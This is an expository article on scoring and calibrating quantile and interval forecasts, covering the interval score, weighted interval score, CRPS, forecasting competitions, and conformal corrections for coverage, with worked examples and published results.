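Reports on forecast intervals often give coverage and average width separately. If two sets of intervals both have the intended coverage, it seems natural to prefer the narrower set.

The café from earlier shows how this can go wrong. Its demand is spread evenly from 18 to 22 on quiet days and from 10 to 30 on busy days, which are equally frequent. Suppose a third forecaster reports the full range on every quiet day and on three out of five busy days. On the other busy days, this forecaster gives 20 as both bounds, so the interval has no width and essentially never contains the outcome.

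| Forecast | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 26 every day | 80% | 12 | 16 |
| True quantiles for each kind of day | 80% | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Full range, or the single value 20 | 80% | 8 | 18 |

The third forecast is best on coverage and width but worst on the interval score, because on the days when the forecast is 20 it misses by an average of 5 units, and the penalty is 10 per unit.

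Adding coverage and width together doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the café's score has a penalty of 1 for each unit of width and 10 for each miss, however large. On a quiet day, widening the interval by one unit catches another 25% of outcomes and reduces the expected penalty for misses by 2.5, so the best interval is the full range. On a busy day, it catches only another 5% and reduces that penalty by 0.5, less than the 1 it adds for width, so the best interval has no width. Askanazi and colleagues call this the Casella paradox and find it typical of losses that trade width against coverage at a fixed rate. The interval score avoids it by penalizing each miss according to how far the outcome falls outside the interval.

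Taylor (2021), in *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts*, describes an even more cynical strategy. Each day, the forecaster randomly puts both bounds above any possible outcome with probability α/2, or both below with probability α/2. Otherwise, the interval is wide enough to contain any possible outcome. Misses then occur at the right rate on each side and without any pattern over time, so the forecasts pass a standard statistical test of coverage despite being useless. A consistent score shows that they are poor, but Taylor worries that an evaluator might still prefer them to an honest forecast that scores better but fails the test.

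The interval score requires the evaluator to specify which quantiles the bounds should be. If forecasters are asked only for "an 80% interval", one may report the equal-tailed interval and another the shortest, and the score will favour the first even if both know the true distribution. Askanazi and colleagues consider the problem of ranking such intervals "perhaps unsolvable" and prefer forecasts of the whole distribution.

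### From one interval to the whole distribution

Asking for quantiles at many levels goes most of the way to a full distribution, and the simplest score for them is the average pinball loss across the levels. Epidemiologists usually present the same quantity as the weighted interval score, or WIS. For K equal-tailed intervals and a median m, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as

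WIS = [½|y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½)

where ISₖ is the interval score of the interval with coverage 1−αₖ. By the identity above, (αₖ/2) ISₖ is the sum of the pinball losses of that interval's two bounds, and ½|y − m| is the pinball loss of the median. The numerator therefore adds up 2K + 1 pinball losses, and dividing by K + ½ makes the WIS exactly twice their average. If the 80% interval runs from 10 to 30, the median is 20 and the outcome is 35, the three pinball losses are 2.5, 7.5 and 4.5, and the WIS is 9.7. A point forecast of 20 would have an absolute error of 15.

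With more and more evenly spaced levels, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which compares the whole forecast CDF with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The squares come from adding up pinball losses. Consider a point x below the outcome. Every quantile with a level τ under F(x) lies below x, so its shortfall includes the small stretch at x, at a price of τ per unit. Adding up τ from 0 to F(x) gives F(x)²/2. At a point above the outcome, the quantiles with levels over F(x) overshoot at a price of 1 − τ, which adds up to (1 − F(x))²/2. Doubling both and integrating over x gives the CRPS, so

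CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ ρτ(y − Q(τ)) dτ

Both the CRPS and the WIS reduce to the absolute error for a point forecast, which puts all the probability on one value. Both are also proper, so a forecaster minimises the expected score by reporting the distribution, or the quantiles, they believe in.

A modest number of quantiles seems to be enough for the WIS to approximate the CRPS closely. Bracher and colleagues rescored 26 models from the 2016/17 season of FluSight, a flu forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and a WIS with 23 quantiles. Two of the models, KCDE and SARIMA, had intervals of similar width. The 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes for SARIMA and 100% for KCDE, so coverage alone would have favoured SARIMA. But KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because SARIMA received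 larger penalties for its misses.

The main alternative for whole distributions is the log score, which depends only on the forecast's probability or density at the actual outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare it with the WIS on two forecasts for a count that turns out to be 190. The first forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first gets a slightly better log score because its heavier tail makes 190 a little less improbable. The second gets a clearly better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first. The log score also cannot be calculated from quantiles alone.

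All proper scores rank the true distribution best in expectation, but they can rank wrong distributions differently. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that the expected CRPS is always higher for a forecast that is too wide by some factor than for one that is too narrow by the same factor. For a standard normal outcome, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.564. Doubling the standard deviation adds 0.092, while halving it adds only 0.046. For normal distributions, the log score penalizes the narrow forecast more. The paper also ranks ten leading COVID-19 forecasters by both scores, and one of them is sixth by the log score and second by the CRPS.

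For a single interval, the level determines whether being too narrow or too wide scores worse. With a standard normal outcome, the correct 80% interval has an expected interval score of 3.51, which rises to 4.44 if the forecaster halves the width and 5.16 if the forecaster doubles it. For a 95% interval, the expected score is 4.68 at the correct width, but halving the width raises it to 8.88, more than the 7.84 from doubling it. A forecaster worried about overconfidence in the tails should therefore look at the outer intervals separately, because the WIS gives their large penalties a small weight.

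### Competitions and forecasting hubs

Large forecasting competitions have used these scores for more than a decade. They specify the quantile levels in advance so that they don't have to compare intervals built from unknown quantiles.

| Competition | Forecasts | Levels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 | Electricity demand and prices, wind and solar power | 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 | Average pinball loss |
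| M5 "Uncertainty" competition | Unit sales at Walmart | 0.005, 0.025, 0.165, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.835, 0.975, 0.995 | Weighted scaled pinball loss |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | US cases, hospitalisations and deaths | 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975, 0.99 | Weighted interval score |

The energy competition attracted 581 participants from 61 countries (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic energy forecasting*). The competition's score was half the WIS for the same 99 quantiles. Evenly spaced quantiles were a natural choice because all the quantities were continuous and most models could produce percentiles easily.

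The M5 competition had a harder problem of scale, because its 42,840 series ranged from single products to the retailer's total sales. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021), in *The M5 uncertainty competition*, list the nine levels, which correspond to the median and intervals of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99%. The formula, which *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) sets out, first divides each series' loss by its typical change from one period to the next:

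scaled loss = average pinball loss over the forecast period / average |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the sales history

It then averages across the levels and takes a weighted average across the series. The divisor comes from past sales, so it doesn't depend on the forecast or the outcome, and the loss remains consistent. Dividing by the outcome would make the loss inconsistent.

Gradient-boosted trees won both the uncertainty competition and the parallel competition for point forecasts. Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), a team mostly from Amazon, had expected neural networks to do best on such data. In *Forecasting with trees*, they attribute the result largely to how well the trees work with little adjustment. They found that none of the top entries reported changing the code of the tree software, and that contestants had instead worked on inputs, settings and combinations of models. They also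 note that carefully tuned neural networks were competitive, taking second and third place for point forecasts. Tree-based methods had reached the top ten in the energy competitions too.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a partnership between the CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. Earlier flu challenges had asked for the probability of each of a fixed set of ranges, but early in the pandemic nobody could define ranges that made sense for both Vermont and California. The Hub used quantiles, which don't require preset ranges. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks. It reported each model's WIS relative to a baseline centred on the previous week's deaths, and adjusted for how difficult each team's chosen forecasts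 were.

The Hub's own ensemble scored best. For most of the period, it took the median of the submitted forecasts at each quantile level. Its relative WIS was 0.61, a 39% improvement on the baseline, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It rarely made the best forecast for a given week and place, but it was seldom far off. Ten of the 28 models, including the baseline, scored no better than the baseline.

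Ranking the models by coverage would have given a very different order in places. One model's 95% intervals covered 87% of outcomes, among the highest figures, yet its relative WIS was 3.17, the worst of all. Another's covered only 52%, but its relative WIS was 0.75. Much of the gap came from where the forecasts were centred: the first model's point forecasts had 2.74 times the baseline's error, and the second's had 0.72 times. A good WIS does not show that the outer bounds are safe, though. A hospital that treated the second model's intervals as a worst case would have seen outcomes outside them about half the time.

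The Hub's scores were also measured in deaths, so large states and severe weeks dominated the averages. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is worse than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. The M5 organisers instead divided each series' score by the series' typical change.

Epidemic forecasters still use the Hub's format. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the field's de facto standard and uses 11 intervals, as the Hub did. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) also scores its models with the WIS. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 levels and adds the interval score for the 80% interval alone.

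General-purpose models such as Toto 2.0 output quantiles at nine levels. An evaluator can average the pinball loss over these levels as a rough version of the CRPS, but two models with the same nine quantiles would get the same score even if one had a far heavier tail.

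## Does the interval contain the outcome as often as it says?

An interval built from fitted quantiles usually contains a smaller share of new outcomes than of the outcomes used to fit it. Part of this shortfall remains even when the model is correct and the new outcomes come from the same distribution, because minimising the loss fits the bounds to one sample.

In the simplest case, with no inputs, a forecaster has 30 independent draws from a continuous distribution and wants a 90% interval. Minimising the pinball loss at levels 0.05 and 0.95 gives the 2nd smallest value and the 29th, and the interval between them contains 28 of the 30 draws, or 93%. The 30 values divide the number line into 31 gaps, counting the two open ends. A 31st draw from the same distribution has the same chance of landing in each gap, because each of the 31 draws is equally likely to have come last. Of these gaps,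 27 lie between the 2nd value and the 29th, so the interval contains the new draw with probability 27/31, about 87%.

That 87% is an average over all the samples the forecaster might have drawn. About one sample in eight gives an interval that covers less than 80% of outcomes. With 300 draws the average coverage is 270/301, or 89.7%, so the problem shrinks quickly as the sample grows when there are only two numbers to estimate.

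### Coverage and the number of inputs

A regression has more to estimate. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out the effect for an outcome that is a linear function of d normally distributed inputs plus independent noise, so that linear quantile regression has exactly the right form. They let d and the number of observations n grow together at a fixed ratio. If the ratio is small and τ is above 0.5, the share of new outcomes at or below the fitted τ quantile is roughly

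τ − (τ − ½) · d/n

whatever the distribution of the noise. With ten observations per input, a fitted 0.9 quantile covers about 86% of new outcomes. Lower quantiles err by the same amount in the other direction. Bai and colleagues prove this for single quantiles and expect intervals to behave similarly. If both bounds err by this much and don't cross, an interval covers about (1 − α)(1 − d/n) of new outcomes. A 90% interval with ten observations per input would then cover 81%.

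Most of the shortfall comes from errors in the coefficients, which make the fitted bound too high for some inputs and too low for others. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and the 0.95 quantile, 1.64, is estimated 0.5 too high for half the inputs and 0.5 too low for the rest. Coverage is then 98.4% in the first half and 87.4% in the second, an average of 92.9%. Outcomes are denser towards the centre of the distribution, so lowering the bound by 0.5 loses more coverage than raising it by 0.5 gains. An error in the intercept can raise or lower coverage.

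In simulations with 100 inputs, coverage agreed closely with the exact version of the theory. The simple formula was accurate for almost every ratio at τ = 0.8, but only for small ratios at 0.9 and 0.95. Across six real datasets, linear fits of the 0.9 quantile covered between 88.6% and 90.1% of test outcomes, while a neural network with hidden layers of 512 units covered between 63% and 88%. The network's coverage was lowest on crime data from US communities, with 100 inputs and 1,599 training examples, but rose to 88% when Bai and colleagues froze all but the last layer. They also prove that when a linear model has enough inputs to pass through every training point, coverage falls to about 50% whatever the value of τ, provided the noise is symmetric.

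The formula is also surprisingly accurate in a much messier setting. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) forecast hourly day-ahead electricity prices in Great Britain, with a separate linear regression for each hour of the day and each quantile level. Each regression had 31 inputs and 364 days of data. The formula predicts that a 90% interval fitted this way will cover 82.3% of prices, and in 2025 the intervals covered 82.3%. The exact match must be partly luck, because prices change over time and the regressions included a penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

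This shortfall arises for a single quantile, so fitting the two bounds separately does not cause it. In *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) train one network for several quantiles at once and still correct its coverage afterwards.

### Calibration and sharpness

Quantile forecasts are calibrated if, at every level τ, a share τ of outcomes falls at or below the τ quantile. They are sharp if the distributions they describe are narrow. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) argues that a low pinball loss can hide poor calibration. It proves that for any finite dataset and any model calibrated on it, another model has a lower pinball loss at every level and worse calibration on the same data. In an extreme case, a model that has memorised the outcomes predicts each one exactly at every level. Its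 loss is zero, but all the outcomes lie at or below its 0.05 quantile, though only 5% should.

Testing on new data would reveal memorisation, but Chung and colleagues also trained a network whose loss on test data kept falling while its calibration on the same data got worse. Its intervals ended up too narrow for the true noise. They then compared four methods on ten signals from a nuclear fusion device. The network trained on the pinball loss had the narrowest intervals for all ten signals but the best calibration for only one.

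The pinball loss combines calibration and sharpness, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, and the true quantiles, which are calibrated, minimise its expected value. Among imperfect forecasts, though, one with worse calibration can score better by being sharper. Suppose a forecaster at the café knows which days will be quiet but is overconfident, and reports 18.8 to 21.2 on quiet days and 14 to 26 on busy ones. These intervals cover 60% of outcomes instead of 80%. Their average interval score is 12, better than the 16 for reporting 14 to 26 every day, which has the right average coverage. The ranking is defensible, because the overconfident forecaster distinguishes the two kinds of day and needs only wider intervals. But an owner who relied on the stated 80% would find outcomes outside the intervals twice as often as expected.

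Chung and colleagues propose training on the interval score as one remedy. On a dataset of concrete strengths, this reduced the average calibration error from 9.3 to 3.7 percentage points and made the intervals about 2.6 times as wide. The true quantiles minimise both the interval score and the pinball loss, so the improvement must come from how the network learns from limited data when the factor 2/α gives the outer levels more weight. This suggests overfitting more than a flaw in what the pinball loss measures, although Chung and colleagues report that ordinary regularisation did not solve the problem in their simulated example.

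### Conformalised quantile regression

If the fitted bounds miss too often, a forecaster can measure the misses on data that the fit has not used and move the bounds to compensate. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, turned this into a procedure with a guarantee, usually abbreviated to CQR:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of m observations.
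2. Fit the lower and upper quantiles on the training set, by any method.
3. For each calibration observation, compute the score E = max(lower − y, y − upper). If the outcome is outside the interval, E is the distance by which it misses. If it is inside, E is negative and its size is the distance to the nearer bound.
4. Let Q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. For a new input, report the interval from lower − Q to upper + Q.

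A positive Q widens every interval, and a negative Q narrows them. The new outcome falls inside its interval exactly when its own score is at most Q. If the m + 1 scores are equally likely to come in any order, the argument from the 30 draws applies again, and the probability of this is at least k/(m + 1). Hence

1 − α ≤ P(outcome inside the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1)

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. With 30 calibration observations, a 90% interval uses the 28th smallest score and covers 28/31, or 90.3%. With fewer than nine, k is larger than m and no finite correction is enough.

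The guarantee holds for any sample size and any quantile model, though a bad model will give wide intervals. It requires the observations to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Romano and colleagues tested 90% intervals on eleven datasets after dividing the outcomes by their mean absolute value. The quantile forest in the table computes its quantiles from the past outcomes that its decision trees group with the new case.

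| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network for the mean, constant conformal margin | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Quantile network | 88.51% | 1.49 |
| Quantile network with CQR | 90.05% | 1.40 |
| Quantile forest | 92.62% | 2.23 |
| Quantile forest with CQR | 90.33% | 1.41 |

CQR gave narrower intervals on average even though it held out half the data for calibration, partly because negative corrections trim intervals that are too wide. Another reason is that the forecaster can choose the levels of the underlying quantiles by cross-validation without losing the guarantee. For the forests, cross-validation favoured levels that gave less than 90% coverage. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) also apply conformal calibration to Bayesian and ensemble methods, and recommend it for methods that calibrate poorly on their own.

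The single correction does not control how many of the misses fall above the interval and how many fall below it. A grid operator that buys upward and downward reserves separately would want each bound to be right. Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each bound using its own errors. It guarantees both miss rates, but it increased the average width of the network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58.

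### Correct on average

CQR guarantees coverage only on average, so coverage can still be too high or too low for particular inputs. With a large calibration set, CQR would extend each end of the overconfident café forecaster's intervals by about 0.67 units. Average coverage would rise from 60% to 80%, and the interval score would improve from 12 to 11.3. But the intervals would cover 93% of quiet days and only 67% of busy ones, because adding 0.67 units to each end widens the interval proportionally much more on a quiet day.

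The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the forecaster might have drawn. The true coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation across these sets of about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration observations and about 1 point with 1,000. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) converts the guarantee into a statement that coverage reaches a chosen minimum with a chosen confidence level.

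Calibrating by group makes coverage more even. Kim and colleagues divide a map into clusters and compute a correction for each, using the overall correction where a cluster has too few observations. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) shows that the conformal correction is itself a quantile regression of the scores with only an intercept, and presents a more general method that adds inputs to that regression. An indicator for busy days would give the café a correction for each kind of day, just as the same indicator made the residual count right within each group.

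### When the future differs from the past

Time series are seldom exchangeable. Prices drift, demand varies by season, and large errors tend to cluster, so last autumn's errors may be a poor guide to this spring's. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows that coverage can stay close to 1−α when the dependence is weak, with error terms that bound the gap, but forecasters seldom know how large those terms are. When Statnett applied CQR to its cable forecasts, coverage moved slightly further from the 80% target, from 80.2% to 81.3%, probably because the calibration and test periods differed by chance.

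Recomputing the correction from recent errors helps when conditions change. Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested this on forecasts of British electricity prices, using a separately fitted neural network for each quantile. They corrected each bound from its own errors, either once, using the second half of 2024, or every day, using the latest 60 days available. The interval scores are for 2025, in pounds per megawatt-hour.

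| Correction | 80% interval: coverage | Score | 90% interval: coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 39.5 | 89.5% | 51.2 |
| Fixed | 84.8% | 39.9 | 91.2% | 51.3 |
| Updated daily | 80.1% | 39.8 | 90.0% | 51.7 |

The daily update achieved almost exactly the intended coverage, while the fixed correction's 80% intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes. Neither improved the interval score. A window can also be too short. When Statnett set its margins from the previous 20 errors of a point forecast, intervals meant to cover 80% of outcomes covered 56%.

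Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, responds to each hit or miss. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, gives the rule as

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed at time t and 0 otherwise, αₜ is the miss rate used to set the interval at time t, and γ is the step size. With a target of 90% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.001. Adding up T of these updates gives

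average miss rate = α − (αₜ₌T₊₁ − α₁)/(γT)

The level αₜ stays bounded because the interval is the whole number line and cannot miss when αₜ is zero or below, and is empty and must miss when αₜ is one or above. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Principato and Stoltz (2025) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* that this holds for arbitrary sequences, without assuming exchangeability. However, the result concerns only the long run, so misses can cluster and intervals can become useless for a while. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six adaptive methods on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, and their coverage ranged from 92.7% to 95%. One of them, a variant of ACI, had an infinite average width, although its median width was similar to the others'.

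Simple methods have performed well against these. Sabashvili compared 90% intervals for more than 3,000 monthly sales series, up to a year ahead, all built on ARIMA, a standard linear forecasting model. ACI reached the target coverage, as did a method that recomputes the margin for each forecast horizon from a rolling window of past errors. The rolling-window method had the best interval score, while ACI ranked behind even ARIMA's own intervals, which assume normal errors. EnbPI and SPCI, two conformal methods designed for time series, had coverage below 90%. They did better on Irish electricity prices, where O'Connor, Bahloul and Rossi (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting*, combined them with quantile regression. Agrawal and O'Sullivan report that the combination had an average interval score of 38.37, only slightly better than the 38.43 and 38.55 of the strongest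 conformal methods alone.

These corrections don't help a model predict when prices will spike. In the 52 hours of 2025 when British prices exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour, the network's 90% intervals contained the price 12% of the time with no correction or the fixed correction, and 19% with the daily update. Because these hours were selected for their high prices, even the true quantiles would cover less than 90% of them. But a quantile forest covered 71%, with intervals only about an eighth wider on average, apparently because it retains past spikes in its leaves. When Agrawal and O'Sullivan combined the network's quantiles with the forest's, coverage in those hours rose to 65%, the average width hardly changed, and the interval score fell from 51.2 to 44.1.

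## What changes when each quantile is fitted on its own?

Agrawal and O'Sullivan trained a separate network for each quantile of the British electricity price, and Statnett fitted a separate model for each bound of its cable forecasts. As with the interval score, adding the pinball losses together and minimising the total would not by itself have changed either set of forecasts.

### Adding the losses together

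Let A(θ₁) be the total pinball loss of the lower bound over the data, where θ₁ holds that bound's parameters, and let B(θ₂) be the same for the upper bound. Suppose θ₁* minimises A and θ₂* minimises B. Then for any other choice of parameters,

A(θ₁) + B(θ₂) ≥ A(θ₁*) + B(θ₂*)

because each term on the left is at least as large as its counterpart on the right. The two separate solutions therefore minimise the sum as well. The converse also holds: if a pair minimises the sum, each member must minimise its own loss, or swapping in a better one would lower the total. The argument works for any number of quantile levels. It also survives positive weights on the losses, and penalties that each involve only one bound's parameters.

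For the shop's ten demands, the 0.15 quantile is 15, with a total loss of 15, and the 0.85 quantile is 31, with a total loss of 29. Raising the lower bound from 15 to 16 increases its loss to 15.5, whatever the upper bound is.

The proof requires that the forecaster can choose θ₁ and θ₂ independently. A shared parameter, a constraint or a penalty on the difference between the bounds prevents this. In *Simultaneous multiple non-crossing quantile regression estimation using kernel constraints*, Liu and Wu (2011) add up the losses at several levels, with a smoothness penalty for each, and require that no coefficient falls as the level rises. Without that requirement, their problem would split into ordinary quantile regressions. If the solutions to those regressions happened to satisfy the requirement, they would also solve the joint problem.

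A neural network with two outputs links them less visibly, through shared hidden layers. If the forecaster froze those layers, training the final weights would again be two separate regressions.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Forecasters use "separate" for at least three things. With separate objectives, the forecaster minimises each pinball loss on its own, which makes no difference if nothing else would have linked the quantiles. With separate models, the quantiles share no parameters, so the fit at one level doesn't inform the fit at another. With separate tuning, the forecaster also chooses the penalty, tree depth or stopping time for each level. Separate models don't require separate tuning. For example, Yao and Franklin grew a set of trees for each bound but used the same settings throughout.

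Software documentation can blur these differences. OpenSTEF's *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a guide to open-source software for forecasting load on electricity grids, says that every forecasting method in the package uses a single model for all its quantiles. But OpenSTEF's draft page *Probabilistic Forecasts and Quantiles* says that the component used with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, trains a separate model for each quantile. The draft's example code supports this, since it passes in an ordinary LightGBM model and a list of quantile levels. One command starts all the fits, so a user could easily assume there was only one model.

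Separate tuning can create differences between quantiles that the data do not contain. Suppose an outcome equals 2x plus noise, where the input x and the noise are both standard normal. Every quantile then has a slope of 2. A ridge penalty, which grows with the square of the slope, shrinks the estimated slopes towards zero. A penalty that lowers the slope at the 0.95 level to 1.8 lowers the median's slope only to about 1.95. The expected pinball loss is flatter around a tail quantile, so the same penalty moves the minimum further.

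Suppose cross-validation selects that penalty for the 0.95 quantile and none for the 0.05 quantile. Even with unlimited data, the 90% interval narrows from 3.7 at x = −2 to 2.9 at x = 2, although the true width is 3.29 everywhere. Its coverage falls from 93% to 85%. A planner would wrongly conclude that the outcome is easier to predict when x is high, because the interval narrows only as a result of the different penalties. Penalties that drop inputs can be even more erratic, keeping an input at levels 0.5 and 0.6 but not at 0.55.

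Decision trees fitted separately for each quantile can split the data in different places. At the café, the tree for the 0.1 quantile might separate quiet days from busy ones while the tree for the 0.9 quantile does not. The lower bound is then 18.4 on quiet days and 12 on busy ones, but the upper bound is 26 every day. Across all days, 10% of outcomes fall beyond each bound, so the interval covers 80% of days overall, but it covers 90% of quiet days and 70% of busy ones.

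Quantiles fitted separately can cross if their fits stop at different times, because tail quantiles take longer to learn. Suppose the outcome is standard normal, and each quantile's estimate starts at zero and moves downhill at each step by 0.1 times the slope of its expected loss. The 0.95 estimate needs about 80 steps to pass 1.28, the true 0.9 quantile. If the forecaster stops it earlier but lets the 0.9 estimate converge, the two cross. If both had run for the same number of steps, the 0.95 estimate would have stayed above the 0.9 estimate.

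### Precision in the tails

Separate models can also waste information. Suppose the outcome is

y = xᵀβ + ε

where the error ε is independent of the inputs x, which have a mean of zero. The inputs shift the whole distribution without changing its shape, so the τ quantile is xᵀβ + b_τ, where b_τ is the τ quantile of the error. The quantile lines are parallel, and data from anywhere in the distribution carry information about the common slope β. A separate fit at the 0.95 level uses only which side of its own line each outcome falls on, in a region where outcomes are sparse. For the slope, the earlier variance formula reduces to

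τ(1 − τ) / f(b_τ)² × C⁻¹/n

where f is the density of the error and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Least squares has the variance of the error, σ², in place of the first factor.

Zou and Yuan (2008), in *Composite quantile regression and the oracle Model Selection Theory*, proposed fitting K levels together with one slope and a separate intercept for each level:

minimise Σₖ Σᵢ ρ_τₖ(yᵢ − bₖ − xᵢᵀβ) over b₁, …, b_K and β

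The first factor in the variance then becomes

Σₖ Σₗ min(τₖ, τₗ)(1 − max(τₖ, τₗ)) / (Σₖ f(bₖ))²

The numerator contains the same covariances between levels as the formula for two sample quantiles given earlier. Errors at opposite ends of the distribution are nearly independent, so they partly cancel when the levels share a slope. For standard normal errors, the formula gives these values:

| Levels used to estimate the slope | Variance factor |
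|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.47 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 2.35 |
| 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 | 1.23 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 | 1.05 |
| None (least squares) | 1.00 |

A forecaster fitting the 0.95 quantile alone would need more than four times as much data to estimate the slope as precisely as by fitting all 19 levels together. Sharing a slope between the two bounds of the interval nearly halves the variance, and adding the median removes most of the remaining excess variance. The gap is larger when the errors have heavier tails. With double exponential errors, the slope fitted at the 0.95 level alone has 14 times the variance of the composite estimate.

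Zou and Yuan compared their composite estimator with least squares using relative efficiency, the variance of the least-squares estimator divided by that of the composite estimator. With many quantile levels, it is 0.955 for normal errors, 1.5 for double exponential errors and 1.9 for errors from a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. They proved that it is always at least 0.70 when the error has a finite variance, and the exact lower bound is 0.864. The relative efficiency of median regression, however, can be arbitrarily close to zero. The composite method also works when the variance is infinite and least squares fails. Nine levels give almost all of the benefit, and Zou and Yuan suggest 19 in practice. *Composite Lp-quantile regression, near quantile regression and the oracle model selection theory* (2025) extends the idea to losses that raise the error to a power p,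 and reports that the result can sometimes be arbitrarily more efficient than both composite quantile regression and least squares.

These figures are for slopes. Each level still needs its own intercept, and pooling does not make the intercept in the tail more precise. With one input and 100 observations with normal errors, the fitted 0.95 quantile has a standard error of about 0.21 at the average input under either method. Two standard deviations from the average, the standard error is 0.47 for the separate fit and 0.29 for the composite fit. The benefit of pooling grows with the number of inputs. Errors in the coefficients cause most of the under-coverage that Bai and colleagues describe, so pooling should reduce that too, provided the slopes are equal across levels.

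### When a shared slope is wrong

*Communication-Constrained Distributed Quantile Regression with Optimal Statistical Guarantees* (2021) calls independence between errors and inputs "arguably too restrictive" for quantile regression, since people often use the method precisely because the spread varies. It considers the more general model

y = xᵀβ + σ(x)e

where e is independent of the inputs and σ(x) sets the spread. The τ quantile is now xᵀβ plus σ(x) times the τ quantile of e, so the slopes generally differ between levels.

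For example, let y = 2x + (1 + 0.5x)e, with x between 0 and 2 and e standard normal. The 0.05 quantile has a slope of 1.18 and the 0.95 quantile has a slope of 2.82, so the true 90% interval widens from 3.3 at x = 0 to 6.6 at x = 2. Composite quantile regression would produce parallel bounds, which would be too far apart near x = 0 and too close together near x = 2.

More data reduces the variance of a separate fit but not the bias of a pooled one. With roughly normal errors, pooling gives a more accurate 0.95 slope only if that slope differs from the pooled one by less than about √(3.4/n), where n is the number of observations and the input and error are each measured in their own standard deviations. This threshold is 0.18 with 100 observations and 0.018 with 10,000.

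*Fast Algorithms for the Quantile Regression Process* fits 91 quantiles of birth weight to data on 2,194,021 births in the United States in 2017. It rejects a constant slope across quantiles for each of its 13 inputs, though a sample this large can reveal even tiny differences. Receiving no prenatal care was associated with a much lower weight at the bottom of the distribution but only a slightly lower one at the top. A single slope for all quantiles would hide that difference, even though doctors worry most about the lowest weights.

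Medical researchers pool slopes when each patient has few measurements. *Reference intervals reimagined with IRIS for earlier detection and better disease monitoring* fits the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles of a person's test results together. In its model, age and sex move both bounds by the same amount, although the width of the interval can vary between people. This is reasonable if ageing only shifts a person's results, but not if it also makes them more variable. One compromise between pooling and separate fitting is to penalize differences between slopes, so that the amount of pooling depends on the data.

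### Computing time

*Tube Loss* (Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra, 2024) provides the most direct measurements of the burden of training twice. It proposes a loss that learns both bounds in one run and compares it with the pinball loss on six time series, using LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network that processes a series step by step. With the pinball loss, each bound of a 95% interval had its own network.

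| Series | Two networks, pinball loss | One network, Tube loss | Ratio | Same batch size and learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity production | 145 s | 58 s | 2.5 | No |
| Sunspots | 839 s | 442 s | 1.9 | Yes |
| Wave height | 5,119 s | 2,733 s | 1.9 | Yes |
| Temperature | 1,135 s | 447 s | 2.5 | No |
| Daily births | 118 s | 43 s | 2.7 | No |
| Beer production | 133 s | 90 s | 1.5 | No |

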